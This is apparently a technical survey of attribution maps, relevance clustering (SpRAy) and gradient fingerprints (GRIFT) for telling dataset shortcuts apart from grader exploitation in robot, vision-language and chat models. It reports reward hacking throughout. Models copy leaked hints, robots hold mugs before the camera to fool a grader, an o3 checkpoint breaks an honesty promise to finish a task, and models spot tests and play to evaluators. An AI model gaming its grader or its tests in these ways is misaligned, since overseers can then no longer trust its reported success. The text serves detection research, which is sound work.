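Positive and negative relevance values within an image can cancel out, so *Real Images, Worse Judgments* adds up their absolute values. This creates a bias towards inputs with many tokens. If each of 1,000 image tokens has a meaningless relevance of 0.01, they total 10, which is more than a single important word with a relevance of 5. Averaging per token removes this bias but can hide a cue that occupies only one small patch.

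Agrawal and colleagues scale the image map and the instruction map separately, so that each adds up to 1. Their maps can show which word mattered most within the instruction, but not whether the instruction mattered more than the image. The word scores would add up to 1 even if the policy ignored its instruction completely. This seriously limits the maps' use for testing whether a robot follows the scene instead of the command.

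Another approach compares two instructions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how the action would change if part of the network's internal activity under one instruction were replaced with the activity from another. The study found that the influence of language, and where in the network it acted, differed between π0.5 and another robot policy, GR00T N1.7.

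### How early decisions affect later ones

Relevance maps for a robot change as it works. Agrawal and colleagues followed Evo-1 as it carried out the command "Rotate the faucet clockwise". The most relevant word was "faucet" at the start and "clockwise" later. In the image, relevance increased on the gripper and the handle as the arm approached. *VLA-Trace* (2026) found a similar pattern in attention when a robot had to turn on a stove and then put a moka pot on it.

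Averaging attribution maps over an attempt can hide a shortcut. Suppose a robot makes 20 decisions and uses the camera background only in the first, to choose which bag to approach. If the background has 80% of the relevance in that decision and none afterwards, its average is 4%. The map for the tenth decision would show the gripper and the tissue bag, because the arm is already next to that bag and would naturally continue. The background affected the tenth decision only indirectly, by determining which bag the arm approached.

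For a chat model, it is possible to trace this kind of influence, because the earlier decisions are words that the model takes as input. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later one, and then follows the contributions back through the reasoning. Suppose the answer to a counting question gets 10% of its relevance directly from the image and 90% from a sentence in the model's reasoning. If that sentence got 80% of its relevance from the image, the image's total share is

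0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

A map of direct contributions alone would suggest that the model barely used the picture.

A robot's actions change what its camera sees later, but ordinary attribution traces a decision back only to the current camera image. Agrawal and colleagues therefore used two kinds of test. In one, they hid part of the image and recorded how the next action would change, but let the robot continue with its original action. In the other, the robot carried out the changed actions, so their effects could accumulate. To test a suspected shortcut, an engineer could change the background only during the first decision and see which bag the robot ends up holding.

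Some policies already output predictions of future reward. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied Atari-playing agents that predict the long-term reward for each possible button press and usually choose the press with the highest prediction. They applied LRP to the prediction for the chosen button. In Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, relevance shifted during training from the ball to the paddle and then to the corners, where the agent had learned to dig tunnels through the wall.

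In Video Pinball, the maps showed no relevance on the flippers because the agent had learned to control the ball by nudging the table. But the maps explain only the reward the agent predicted, so they can't show whether the game should have awarded those points.

### Explaining the grader's score

The same methods apply to the score from a learned reward model. For a grader of chat responses, an engineer can divide the score's relevance among the image, the question and the response. If almost none of it falls on the image, the grader may be judging the response by its wording, as the one trained on POVID seemed to do. For a general-purpose model used as a judge, the engineer could attribute the difference between the logits for a high mark and a low one. A fixed rule may have no useful gradient, but an engineer can usually read its code.

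With a reward model, as with a policy, it often helps to explain the difference between two outputs. The reward model Robometer gave high scores to robots that opened the wrong drawer. To find out why, an engineer could apply integrated gradients to a video of such an attempt, with a video of an idle robot as the baseline. By completeness, the attributions would add up to the difference between the two videos' scores. Relevance on the moving drawer front would suggest that the grader rewards opening any drawer, while relevance on the arm would suggest that it rewards movement. However, integrated gradients relies on unrealistic blends of the two videos, so the engineer should check the result by editing the original video and scoring it again.

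## How clustering explanations reveals distinct strategies

A relevance map explains one output for one input, so it can expose a shortcut only when that input contains the cue. In the dataset from which a classifier learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag, only about a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. An engineer who checked ten of those photographs at random would have had an 11% chance of seeing no tag. If only 2% had carried the tag, the chance would have been 82%. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that some maps can look sensible even though the model relies on a cue, so you would have to examine many maps by hand before ruling out a shortcut.

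Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar relevance maps so that an engineer can look at a few from each group instead of all of them. The engineer interprets each group, called a relevance cluster, as one strategy of the model.

SpRAy is most useful when the cue appears in only some inputs. If every horse photograph had the tag in the same corner, the maps might all look alike and form a single cluster, but then any one map would show the problem.

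### From maps to clusters

For an image classifier, SpRAy examines one class at a time:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image in the class, using LRP.
2. Shrink each map to a small grid, such as 20 × 20, by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Build a graph that links each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the maps are connected.
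5. Use a jump in the eigenvalues to choose the number of clusters, then assign each map to one.
6. Look at some images and maps from each cluster.

Shrinking the maps gives them all the same shape and speeds up the later steps. The exact size seems to matter little, since Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

In the graph, the link wᵢⱼ between maps i and j is 1 if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise. They set k to the logarithm of the number of maps, so each map has only a few neighbours. If W is the matrix of links and D is a diagonal matrix with each map's number of links, the Laplacian is

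L = D − W

Suppose we give each map i a number fᵢ. Then

fᵀLf = Σ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all linked pairs. This total is small when linked maps have similar numbers. If the graph consists of two unconnected parts, we can give every map in one part a 1 and every map in the other a 0, and the total is zero. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of unconnected parts.

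If maps 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to one another and maps 4 and 5 are linked only to each other, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3. The jump after the second eigenvalue, called the eigengap, indicates two clusters. Real clusters usually have some links between them. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between maps 3 and 4 raises the second eigenvalue to about 0.08 and leaves the third close to 2, so the eigengap still indicates two clusters.

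The eigenvectors with small eigenvalues then give each map new coordinates. In the example, maps 1, 2 and 3 end up close together, and maps 4 and 5 form a separate group. A simple method such as k-means can now separate the two groups. K-means places a chosen number of centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest centre. Delzer and Bender suggest that using the eigenvectors first helps because it can find irregularly shaped clusters, which k-means alone would split.

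### Red zeros and white zeros

Delzer and Bender demonstrate the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They coloured half of the zeros red and left all the other digits white, so a classifier could recognise a red zero by its colour alone. When they applied SpRAy to the zeros, the maps formed two clusters, one where the classifier relied on colour and one where it relied on the digit's shape.

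An ordinary heat map could easily fail to show this difference. The colour and the shape occupy the same pixels, and heat maps usually add up the relevance of the red, green and blue channels, so the maps for both kinds of zero could highlight the pen stroke. One solution is to keep the colour channels separate, and another is to cluster the relevance of channels deeper in the network.

### The copyright tag and the padded sky

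Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of an image, and the other was a deep neural network. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 80.5% and 81.6%, but only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the copyright tag.

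The network's maps for horses formed one main cluster, and so did the photographs. The Fisher vector classifier's maps formed four clusters. One contained horses with riders, another contained hurdles and other features of show jumping, and the other two contained the tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones. The tag probably produced two clusters because it fell in different cells of the shrunken grid, so the number of clusters can overstate the number of strategies. A cue that changed position between images might not form a cluster at all.

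The researchers had already found the tag by inspecting maps by hand, so the neural network's aeroplane class was a better test of SpRAy. In that class, SpRAy found a cue that manual inspection had missed. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by copying the pixels along its edges. Photographs of aeroplanes often have plain sky at the top and bottom, which the padding extended into smooth bands. In one small cluster, the relevance was concentrated on those bands.

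The researchers then replaced the copied pixels with other kinds of padding. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score for photographs of aeroplanes. Random noise lowered it most, and sky-blue bands lowered it much less than bands of random colours. In photographs of other things, plain bands at the top and bottom raised the aeroplane score more than plain bands at the sides. The cluster had suggested examining the padding, and these tests confirmed that the network had learned to associate smooth borders with aeroplanes, although it didn't depend on them heavily.

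### What the Atari clusters separated

Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied SpRAy to their Atari-playing agents, using about 95 seconds of play from each of two games. Each map explained the action the agent chose at one moment. In Breakout, the largest cluster came from early in the game, when the brick wall was mostly intact. A smaller cluster came from the end, when the agent had dug its tunnel and was keeping the ball above the wall.

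The maps for Video Pinball formed three main clusters. One came from the opening phase, in which the agent steered the ball through a target at the top right exactly four times to earn an extra ball. The agent then moved the ball to the left side and repeatedly sent it through another target for points. This second phase took up about half of the recording and produced two clusters, one for when the ball was high and one for when it was low.

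The agent controlled the ball by nudging the table in all of these phases. The clusters separated stages of the game and positions of the ball, but not nudging from ordinary play, because there was no ordinary play to compare it with. The researchers noticed the nudging by looking at individual maps and then watching the corresponding parts of the game.

The paper describes the nudging as a "game loophole" and the copyright tag as a dataset artefact, but discusses both under the heading of Clever Hans strategies and other undesired behaviour. In an appendix on whether the pinball agent is cheating, the paper concludes that the agent plays by the rules but exploits a weak point in them. A real pinball machine would end the turn after a few strong shoves, while the Atari version let the agent nudge constantly as long as it stayed below a threshold.

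Whether this is grader exploitation depends on the true score. If the aim is to score points in the Atari game, the reward is accurate. If the aim is to play pinball in a way that would work on a real table, the game's reward for nudging is too high, and training reinforced it. The horse classifier is a clear dataset shortcut, since it learned from labelled photographs without a reward. The researchers used the same kind of relevance map in both cases and told the causes apart by knowing what was in the photographs and how the game penalised nudging.

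### Ranking a thousand classes

An engineer can compare the eigenvalues for 20 classes by eye, but the ImageNet photograph collection has 1,000 classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended SpRAy with a score for how distinct a class's clusters are, so engineers can start with the classes that score highest.

The score compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them. If the maps lie along a single line, the comparison is

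R = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)² / Σₖ Σᵢ (xᵢ − μₖ)²

where xᵢ is the position of map i in cluster k, μₖ is the mean of that cluster and μ is the overall mean. Suppose four maps lie at 0, 2, 10 and 12, and the clusters are the first two and the last two. The cluster means are 1 and 11, the overall mean is 6, and R is 50/4, or 12.5. If the maps lie at 0, 2, 4 and 6 instead, R is only 2. With more dimensions, the method first finds the directions that separate the clusters best. The right number of clusters is unknown, so the final score, τ, is an average over several clusterings.

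Anders and colleagues tested the score, τ, on ten versions of MNIST. For each version, they gave a distinctive colour to 20% of the examples of one digit and trained a network. They then coloured every test image to see whether the network would mistake other digits for the one coloured in training. For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy fell from 98% to 99% on uncoloured images to below 30% on coloured ones, and τ was high. The score missed the digit 8, where τ was close to zero although the colour often misled the network. For the digit 1, τ was high although the colour caused relatively little confusion.

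The ImageNet class with the most striking score was "laptop". It had a large cluster of near-identical pictures of the same computer from the same angle, with different patterns on the lid. Other classes had clusters of maps that highlighted a watermark on photographs of garbage trucks, the heads of mannequins wearing stoles, or Chinese characters across pictures of cartons.

To check the ranking, the researchers manually looked for suspicious cues in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 chosen at random. A high score was a strong sign of a suspicious cue, but some of the lowest-scoring classes had one too. The researchers used their own judgment to decide what should count as part of each class, so another team might have judged some cues differently.

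A distinct cluster can also be harmless. In the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The suspicious cluster, in which every picture showed a man's bare torso, ranked third out of 32. It stood out most clearly in an intermediate layer of the network, while simple cues such as borders and watermarks tended to stand out in maps of the image itself.

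Even a genuine artefact may have little effect on the model's decisions. Anders and colleagues pasted several of the artefacts they had found onto every test image from 100 classes. A pattern of jigsaw pieces caused accuracy to collapse, but the garbage-truck watermark barely changed it. They then continued training with the jigsaw pattern added to images from all the classes, so that the pattern no longer predicted "jigsaw puzzle". Accuracy on images with the pattern recovered to about 50%.

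Unusual inputs can also be sought without relevance maps, by looking for outliers in a trained network's internal activity. Anders and colleagues tested this in another experiment, where they added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in the training data. The search did no better than chance at finding the pictures with the patch. When they instead put the patch on pictures of other things and changed the labels to "aeroplane", the same search found them perfectly. A frog labelled as an aeroplane is an outlier among aeroplanes, but an aeroplane with a grey patch still resembles the others. They tested SpRAy on different data, so it isn't certain that relevance maps would have exposed the patch. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy also has difficulty with complex cues and very rare groups.

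### Gradient fingerprints

Clustering relevance maps is awkward for a chat model, because every word of a response has its own map. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues published GRIFT (short for "gradient fingerprint"), which instead clusters whole responses from reward-trained language models. It represents each response by how the model's weights would have to change to make that response more likely.

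For a prompt x and a response y, the starting point is the standard training loss for language models:

ℒ = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to each token of the response. Its gradient with respect to the weights shows how to change them to raise or lower that probability. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that a response copied from a leaked answer produces a different gradient from one in which the model solved the problem, even if the two read alike. GRIFT tests this in six steps:

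1. Measure how much each layer changes the model's internal representation of the response, and select the five layers that change it most.
2. Insert adapters into those layers. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that can be trained while the original weights stay fixed.
3. Calculate the gradient for the adapters only.
4. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix to compress it to 1,024 numbers, then scale the result to a length of 1. This is the fingerprint.
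5. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means.
6. Take the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and have an expert label them. The cluster with the larger share of honest solutions becomes the "non-hacking" cluster, and the other becomes the "hacking" cluster.

In the experiments, a language model, GPT-5.3, acted as the expert. It could read the prompts and responses but wasn't told what the loophole was.

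Selecting layers made the calculation about 3.6 times faster. It also improved detection, perhaps because the excluded layers added more noise than information. The random projection loses some detail but roughly preserves which gradients point in similar directions.

Every response then gets a score between 0 and 1. If d₁ is the squared distance from its fingerprint to the centre of the hacking cluster, and d₀ is the squared distance to the centre of the non-hacking cluster, the score is

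S = exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₀) + exp(−d₁))

With d₁ = 0.5 and d₀ = 1.0, the score is about 0.62, so the response is somewhat more likely to be a hack than not.

GRIFT and SpRAy both group outputs by how the model produced them, and both need someone to interpret the groups. A SpRAy cluster comes with relevance maps that highlight part of the image, such as the corner with the tag. GRIFT's gradient fingerprints have no such maps, so an engineer has to read the responses in a group to work out what they have in common.

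### How well the fingerprints worked

Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT on three tasks at several points during training. The prompts in the mathematics and programming tasks contained a hidden hint. The logic task used multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, where a model could earn the reward by guessing.

For mathematics and programming, the researchers used the wrong-hint test from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* to set the ground truth. A response that was correct with the right hint counted as hacking if it failed with a wrong one, and as non-hacking otherwise. The logic questions had no hint to change, so they used GPT-5 to judge whether the reasoning supported the answer.

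The table gives each method's F1 score, which is high only if the method catches most of the hacks and raises few false alarms. TRACE, which comes from the same paper as the wrong-hint test, cuts the model's reasoning short at various points and makes it answer immediately. A model that got the answer from a hint can give it early. In the last column, a language model read the response and judged it.

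| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Model reading the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Programming | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |
| Mathematics, early in training | 67% to 77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |

The gradients seem to contain information that the text does not. At the first mathematics checkpoint, GRIFT reached an F1 of 77%, compared with 65% for clustering the model's internal representations and 58% for clustering the text of the responses. Hacking and honest responses had similar lengths, so GRIFT was not just separating long answers from short ones.

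The comparison still favours GRIFT in one respect, because GPT-5.3 labelled its 32 sample responses, while the model that read responses on its own was older and smaller, with 32 or 72 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues say having a leading model read every response would have been much more expensive. A stronger model might have narrowed the gap, particularly in programming.

GRIFT failed once hacking became nearly universal. By step 20 of the mathematics training, 92% of responses were hacks and GRIFT's F1 had fallen to 16%. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so when honest solutions are rare, it groups many hacks with them. Wang and colleagues argue that early detection matters more than late detection because developers can still intervene. That is reasonable for a developer who monitors training from the start, but an engineer who receives a finished policy may only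 see the late stage.

The clusters were also less pure than the expert's labels suggested. In programming, GPT-5.3 judged 94% to 100% of the samples from the non-hacking cluster to be honest, but only 55% to 59% of the cluster passed when the researchers changed the hints. In the hacking cluster, about 9% passed. The expert had correctly identified the better cluster, but nearly half of the responses in it were still hacks.

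Filtering responses with GRIFT nevertheless improved later training. The researchers stopped the mathematics training early, sampled correct answers from the model and trained it further on those that GRIFT classed as non-hacking. This raised accuracy without help from the hint from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% for TRACE and 32.0% for random selection. A model trained without hints from the start reached 48.4%. In programming, GRIFT raised accuracy from 19.6% to 23.3%, while TRACE and random selection lowered it.

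### Two clusters and one label for hacking

GRIFT always divides the responses into two clusters, whereas SpRAy uses the eigengap to choose the number. On the logic questions, the fingerprints formed roughly two groups at step 10, but a third had appeared by step 25, and F1 fell from 83% to 77%. Allowing more clusters lowered F1 in a test on mathematics, from 75% with two clusters to 72% with three and 63% with four. Spectral clustering with a nearest-neighbour graph, the approach used in SpRAy, reached only 57%.

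All three tasks used only text. The same kind of gradient should be computable for a vision-language policy, but the clusters might reflect differences between images or tasks instead of strategies. For a robot that folds shirts and makes coffee, k-means could easily produce one cluster for each task. The expert would also have to judge videos of movements without any written reasoning.

A larger obstacle is that Wang and colleagues define hacking to include exploiting both leaked answers and faulty graders, so they did not build GRIFT to tell the two apart. They also tested it only on leaked answers and guesses, and their ground truth for mathematics and programming is a test of whether the model relied on a cue. GRIFT's results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect grader exploitation.

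If a policy both exploited its grader and relied on dataset shortcuts, GRIFT could put the two behaviors in the same cluster. For example, a model might copy leaked answers on some mathematics problems and, on others, add a minus sign because its grader accepts any negative number. An expert could reasonably label both kinds of response as hacking. An engineer would then know which responses to distrust, but not whether to remove the leaked answers, repair the grader, or do both.

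## What it takes to name the cause of a strategy

Relevance maps and clusters can show what a policy relies on, but not whether its training data or its grader is to blame. This would be true even if the maps and clusters contained no errors. The argument has three premises:

1. A relevance map depends only on the trained network, the input and the settings of the attribution method.
2. Different training histories can produce networks that behave the same way on the inputs an engineer examines.
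3. Grader exploitation and dataset shortcuts differ in why training reinforced the behaviour.

If two training histories produce the same network, they also produce the same maps, whether the cause was grader exploitation or a dataset shortcut. To name the cause, an engineer needs to know what scores the behaviour earned and how training changed the behaviour.

### Two models with the same map

Suppose two chat models learn to say whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. In Model A's training data, a hospital's marker appears on every X-ray that shows pneumonia and on no others, and its grader rewards correct diagnoses. In Model B's training data, the marker appears on half of the X-rays from sick patients and half of those from healthy ones. Its grader is a learned reward model that gives full reward to "pneumonia" when the marker is visible and to "healthy" when it isn't.

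Both models learn to rely on the marker, and the relevance maps for both are brightest there. Model A has a dataset shortcut, so its developers need X-rays in which the marker doesn't predict the disease. Model B exploits its grader, and such X-rays wouldn't help because it has already trained on them. Scores on the training X-rays are enough to tell the models apart, since model A is right every time, while model B earns full reward but is right only half the time.

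Integrated gradients meets Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that networks giving the same output for every input get the same attribution map. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves the same property for a version that accounts for how the inputs affect one another. The proof holds the assumed links between inputs fixed, since changing them is meant to change the map. An engineer's settings can therefore alter a map, but the training history can affect it only through the network.

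Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't have this property, so its maps could in principle reflect how a network was trained. To use them this way, an engineer would first have to compare many networks with known training histories and find a difference that reliably distinguishes grader exploitation from dataset shortcuts. Even then, the maps would be identical for two histories that led to the same weights.

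Networks that agree on the inputs examined may differ on others. Their gradient maps can then differ too, because gradients describe how the output changes when the input changes. This would show that the networks compute their answers differently, but not why training produced those computations.

Maps can still help to identify a cause when the engineer already knows the history, as with the horse classifier and its copyright tag.

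### Exploits that don't depend on the image

One objection is that a policy that hardly uses its image may be more likely to be exploiting its grader, because exploits often concern the form of the output. Yao and colleagues rewarded one exact refusal sentence, and their models learned to refuse regardless of what the picture showed. The relevance attributed to the image should fall in such a case.

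However, dataset shortcuts can have the same effect. The medical model that Zafar and colleagues tested had probably learned cues in the wording of its questions, so relevance would fall on the text even though the problem came from the data.

Some exploits also depend heavily on the image. *SOLE-R1* describes robots that learned to place the camera or objects so that a vision-language grader reported success. Some graders mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. In a manual review of 100 attempts across several graders, false perception of success was the main error in 42% of cases for GPT-5, 38% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 9% for the specially trained SOLE-R1 grader. A robot that arranges objects for the camera has to track them in the image, so its relevance maps could look much like those of a robot doing the task.

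Chat models can also exploit a grader by using the image. A model that earns points for visual evidence by naming the knives in a picture has to recognise them. Low image relevance is therefore a reason to test for both grader exploitation and dataset shortcuts, but it doesn't strongly favour one over the other.

### Strategies that appear only after reward training

If a cluster is missing from the reference policy and appears after reward training, the training caused the change. But it may have done so by strengthening a cue in the data, so the cluster does not necessarily come from the grader.

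Yang and colleagues give a clear example, using a tag that resembles a web-index label. Before reward training, their language model almost never searched the web on school mathematics problems, with or without the tag. After reward training with the tag on every factual question, adding it to the mathematics problems raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points, compared with only 1.4 points after training without the tag. The grader rewarded only correct final answers in both cases, so the difference came from the data and not from the grader overrating answers.

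They also varied how reliably a cue went with questions that needed a search, this time using an instruction about answer format as the cue and testing on harder mathematics problems. The cue raised the share of searches by 21.7 points when it always went with such questions in training, by 11.7 points when it did so 80% of the time, and not at all at 70%. Each result comes from a single training run of a text-only, 7-billion-parameter model, so the exact threshold may not carry over to other models.

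Reward training probably strengthened this shortcut because it taught the model to search well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics hardly improved. Code-like tags on the mathematics problems produced no comparable rise in needless Python calls. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model links a cue to a tool only once it can use the tool reliably. A new cluster may therefore be a side effect of learning the task.

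Exploits can also exist before reward training. The robot that Luo and colleagues trained with Robometer sometimes opened the wrong drawer from the start, so an engineer who looked only for new clusters would have missed the exploit.

### Evidence that can identify the cause

The most useful addition to a set of clusters is each cluster's average reward and average true score. A cluster with high reward and a low true score is a candidate for grader exploitation. If both are high, the grader is probably accurate on those episodes, but the policy may still be relying on a cue.

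Scores can't replace maps, because a correct answer earns the same score however the model reached it. *Evidence-RL* states this formally for graders that read only text. Let Q be the question, Y the answer, S the score, and G whether the answer relied on the evidence in the picture. Then

I(S;G|Y,Q) = 0

Once you know the question and the answer, the score adds no information about whether the model used the evidence. A more capable judge doesn't change this if it still sees only the text.

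Comparing the trained policy with the reference policy shows whether reward training reinforced a strategy. A strategy that was just as common before reward training doesn't count as exploitation. An engineer can run both policies on the same inputs, assign the reference policy's maps to the existing clusters, and compare each cluster's share of episodes. The newly rewarded failure rate serves a similar purpose for individual responses.

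To test for a dataset shortcut, the engineer has to change the cue. When each task has its own cue, swapping the cues between tasks works well, as in the viewpoint test by Gerigk and colleagues. They count an episode as a shortcut only if the robot attempts the task originally paired with the cue, which separates following the cue from generally poor performance.

The engineer still has to decide whether the feature is a shortcut. Kim and colleagues point out that a background pattern can be irrelevant in one setting and part of the task in another. If the instruction is to put a mug on the red mat, the policy should rely on the mat.

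### Changing the grader

The most direct way to test whether the grader's errors reinforced a behaviour is to correct the grader, continue training and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer. A second copy of the policy should continue training with the old grader for the same number of steps, since the behaviour might have become rarer without the correction.

*SOLE-R1* shows that changing the grader can change how robots fail, even when the tasks and the learning method stay the same. When the researchers retrained their grader without recordings of genuinely unsuccessful robot attempts, the robots more often ended up with high perceived success and low true success. When the researchers instead removed the grader's written reasoning, its rewards became flatter and noisier, and more of the failures had low perceived success.

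A drop in a behaviour after the grader changes is evidence of exploitation only if the behaviour also had a large grader gap before the change. The drop alone isn't proof, because Yang and colleagues' penalty for needless searches also suppressed a dataset shortcut.

With a language model, researchers can instead change what the model believes about its grader. The difficulty is the same as with maps, since a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues its developers' goal behave identically as long as the grader rewards that goal. To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the developers' leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

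They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reward training, before any safety training. The test was a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The behaviour became much more sensitive to beliefs about the grader as training went on.

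This result is good evidence that a model is tracking its grader, but the opposite result wouldn't rule out the grader as the cause. A policy can learn a habit that earns undeserved reward without any belief about where the reward comes from. That is probably the usual case for a robot policy, which may have no concept of a grader that documents could change.

### Comparing what the policy and the grader rely on

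An engineer can also examine the grader to find which features it overrates, then check whether the policy produces them. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to examine a reward model that scores steps of mathematical reasoning. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites the reward model's internal activity as a set of features that people can often interpret. The paper then compares each feature's activity on incorrect steps that received high scores with its activity on all other steps. Features with a large difference may have caused the reward model to overrate the incorrect steps.

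*IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, and writes the inferred reward as a sum:

R = ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + C

Each f is a feature of the response, ω is its weight and C is a constant. The method calculates how much each feature adds to the reward on responses already known to be exploits. A feature such as helpfulness may raise the reward of nearly every response, so the method flags a feature only if it raises the reward on the exploits and also scores at least two standard deviations above typical on an index of hacking.

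Both methods need examples of overrated outputs, so they depend on a true score. They can explain a gap that someone has already found, and may point to a repair.

When the policy and the grader rely on the same feature, this suggests grader exploitation only if the feature is outside the task. When a robot successfully places a mug, both should rely on the mug. It would be more suspicious if the grader's score rose with the mug's size in the image and the robot had learned to bring the mug close to the camera.

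### A worked example with 1,000 episodes

Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a coaster. In most of its training demonstrations, the coaster lay on a red mat. During reward training, a vision-language model graded each attempt from a single camera. An engineer records 1,000 episodes, clusters their relevance maps and has people check whether each attempt succeeded. The table gives results invented for this example.

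| Cluster | Episodes | Location of relevance | Reward | True score | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaster | 600 | Mug and coaster | 0.95 | 0.93 | None |
| Mat | 250 | Red mat | 0.92 | 0.90 | True score falls to 0.35 when the mat moves |
| Camera | 150 | Mug, held before the camera | 0.96 | 0.08 | Share falls from 15% to 2% after training with a two-camera grader |

In the coaster cluster, the robot relies on the right objects, usually succeeds and receives an accurate reward. Nothing there needs repair.

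The mat cluster has a grader gap of only 0.02, so the engineer would not notice a problem from the scores alone. But the robot seems to find the coaster by looking for the mat, since the true score falls by 0.55 when the engineer moves the mat and leaves the coaster in place. This is a dataset shortcut, and the remedy is to collect demonstrations with the coaster in other places.

The camera cluster has a gap of 0.88. In these episodes, the robot holds the mug in front of the camera, where it appears to be on the coaster, but a second camera would show it in mid-air. To establish exploitation, the engineer also has to show that training reinforced this behaviour because it scored highly. Suppose the reference policy did this in 3% of episodes, reward training raised the share to 15%, and further training with a two-camera grader lowered it to 2%. The evidence for exploitation is strong if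 the share stays near 15% in a copy that is trained further for the same length of time with the old grader. The remedy is to keep the second camera.

Averages over the whole policy would be much less useful. The average reward is 0.944 and the average true score is 0.795, a grader gap of 0.149. If moving the mat affects only the mat cluster, the cue drop for the whole policy is about 0.14. These figures suggest that both failures are present, but don't show which episodes are responsible. Splitting the results by cluster shows that the camera episodes account for 89% of the grader gap and the mat episodes for all of the cue drop.

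The maps are most useful for finding the mat, because the robot usually succeeded in those episodes and the grader correctly rewarded it. The engineer could have found the camera trick without maps by watching episodes with high reward and a low true score.

### When an exploit has the same map as honest work

Suppose instead that the coaster remains visible behind the raised mug. The maps for the camera episodes might then highlight the mug and the coaster, exactly as in the honest placements. Clustering would merge the two groups into one cluster of 750 episodes, with these averages:

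reward = (600 × 0.95 + 150 × 0.96)/750 = 0.952

true score = (600 × 0.93 + 150 × 0.08)/750 = 0.76

The gap is 0.19 in the merged cluster and 0.88 in the camera episodes alone. An engineer could easily attribute the smaller gap to a slightly generous grader and a robot that sometimes misses. The maps would add to the false reassurance because they highlight the two objects that matter.

The true scores of individual episodes still reveal the problem. If each attempt either succeeds or fails, the merged cluster contains 180 failures, of which 138 are camera episodes and 42 are honest attempts that went wrong. An engineer who watched ten random failures would expect to see the mug held in front of the camera in about eight. It therefore makes sense to check the spread of scores within each cluster as well as the average, and to split the cluster when the failures look alike.

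### Limits of interventions

Editing an input can disturb a model in ways that have nothing to do with the cue. *Evidence-RL* explains this by dividing the internal features of an image region into two parts:

h = b + e

Here b is a baseline that fits the surroundings and e is the evidence that bears on the answer. A good edit removes e and leaves b. Setting all the features to zero removes both, and replacing them with random noise adds something new. Replacing them with the average of neighbouring features keeps most of b.

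Using the average worked best, but not by much. It scored 0.669 on a measure of how well the test discriminates, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.641 for zeros and 0.629 for noise. Randomly masking parts of the whole image did no better than chance. Even the best edit gave a fairly noisy signal, so an engineer should repeat the edit on other regions and use many examples.

Moving a real mat avoids these artificial features, but it could still make the task harder, for instance by leaving a fold in the robot's way. The engineer could move another object of similar size as a control. If the true score falls as much as it did with the mat, the robot may just be sensitive to any change in the scene.

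The true score can also be wrong, especially when it comes from another model, as it did for Yao and colleagues. In the mug example, suppose the true score came from a judge that accepted every real success and 60% of the failures in the camera cluster. The measured true score would be

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.60 = 0.632

and the gap would shrink from 0.88 to about 0.33. If the judge used the same single camera and made the same mistakes as the grader, the gap would disappear and the exploit would look like honest work. A good true score needs information that the grader lacks, such as a second camera or a simulator's record of contact.

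Retraining is usually the most expensive test, especially on a physical robot. It requires a control run with the old grader, and preferably several runs with each grader because results vary. The new grader may also have faults that the policy could learn to exploit. Rescoring the recorded episodes with the new grader is a cheaper first step. It shows whether the new grader rejects the exploit, but not whether retraining would remove it from the policy.

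Capable chat models may also recognise that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that were told what a grader preferred, identified this as a trap and did what they thought the evaluators wanted. This is one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning instead of stating the preference in the prompt. An obviously edited image could cause the same problem.

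### An attempt to detect hacking from logs

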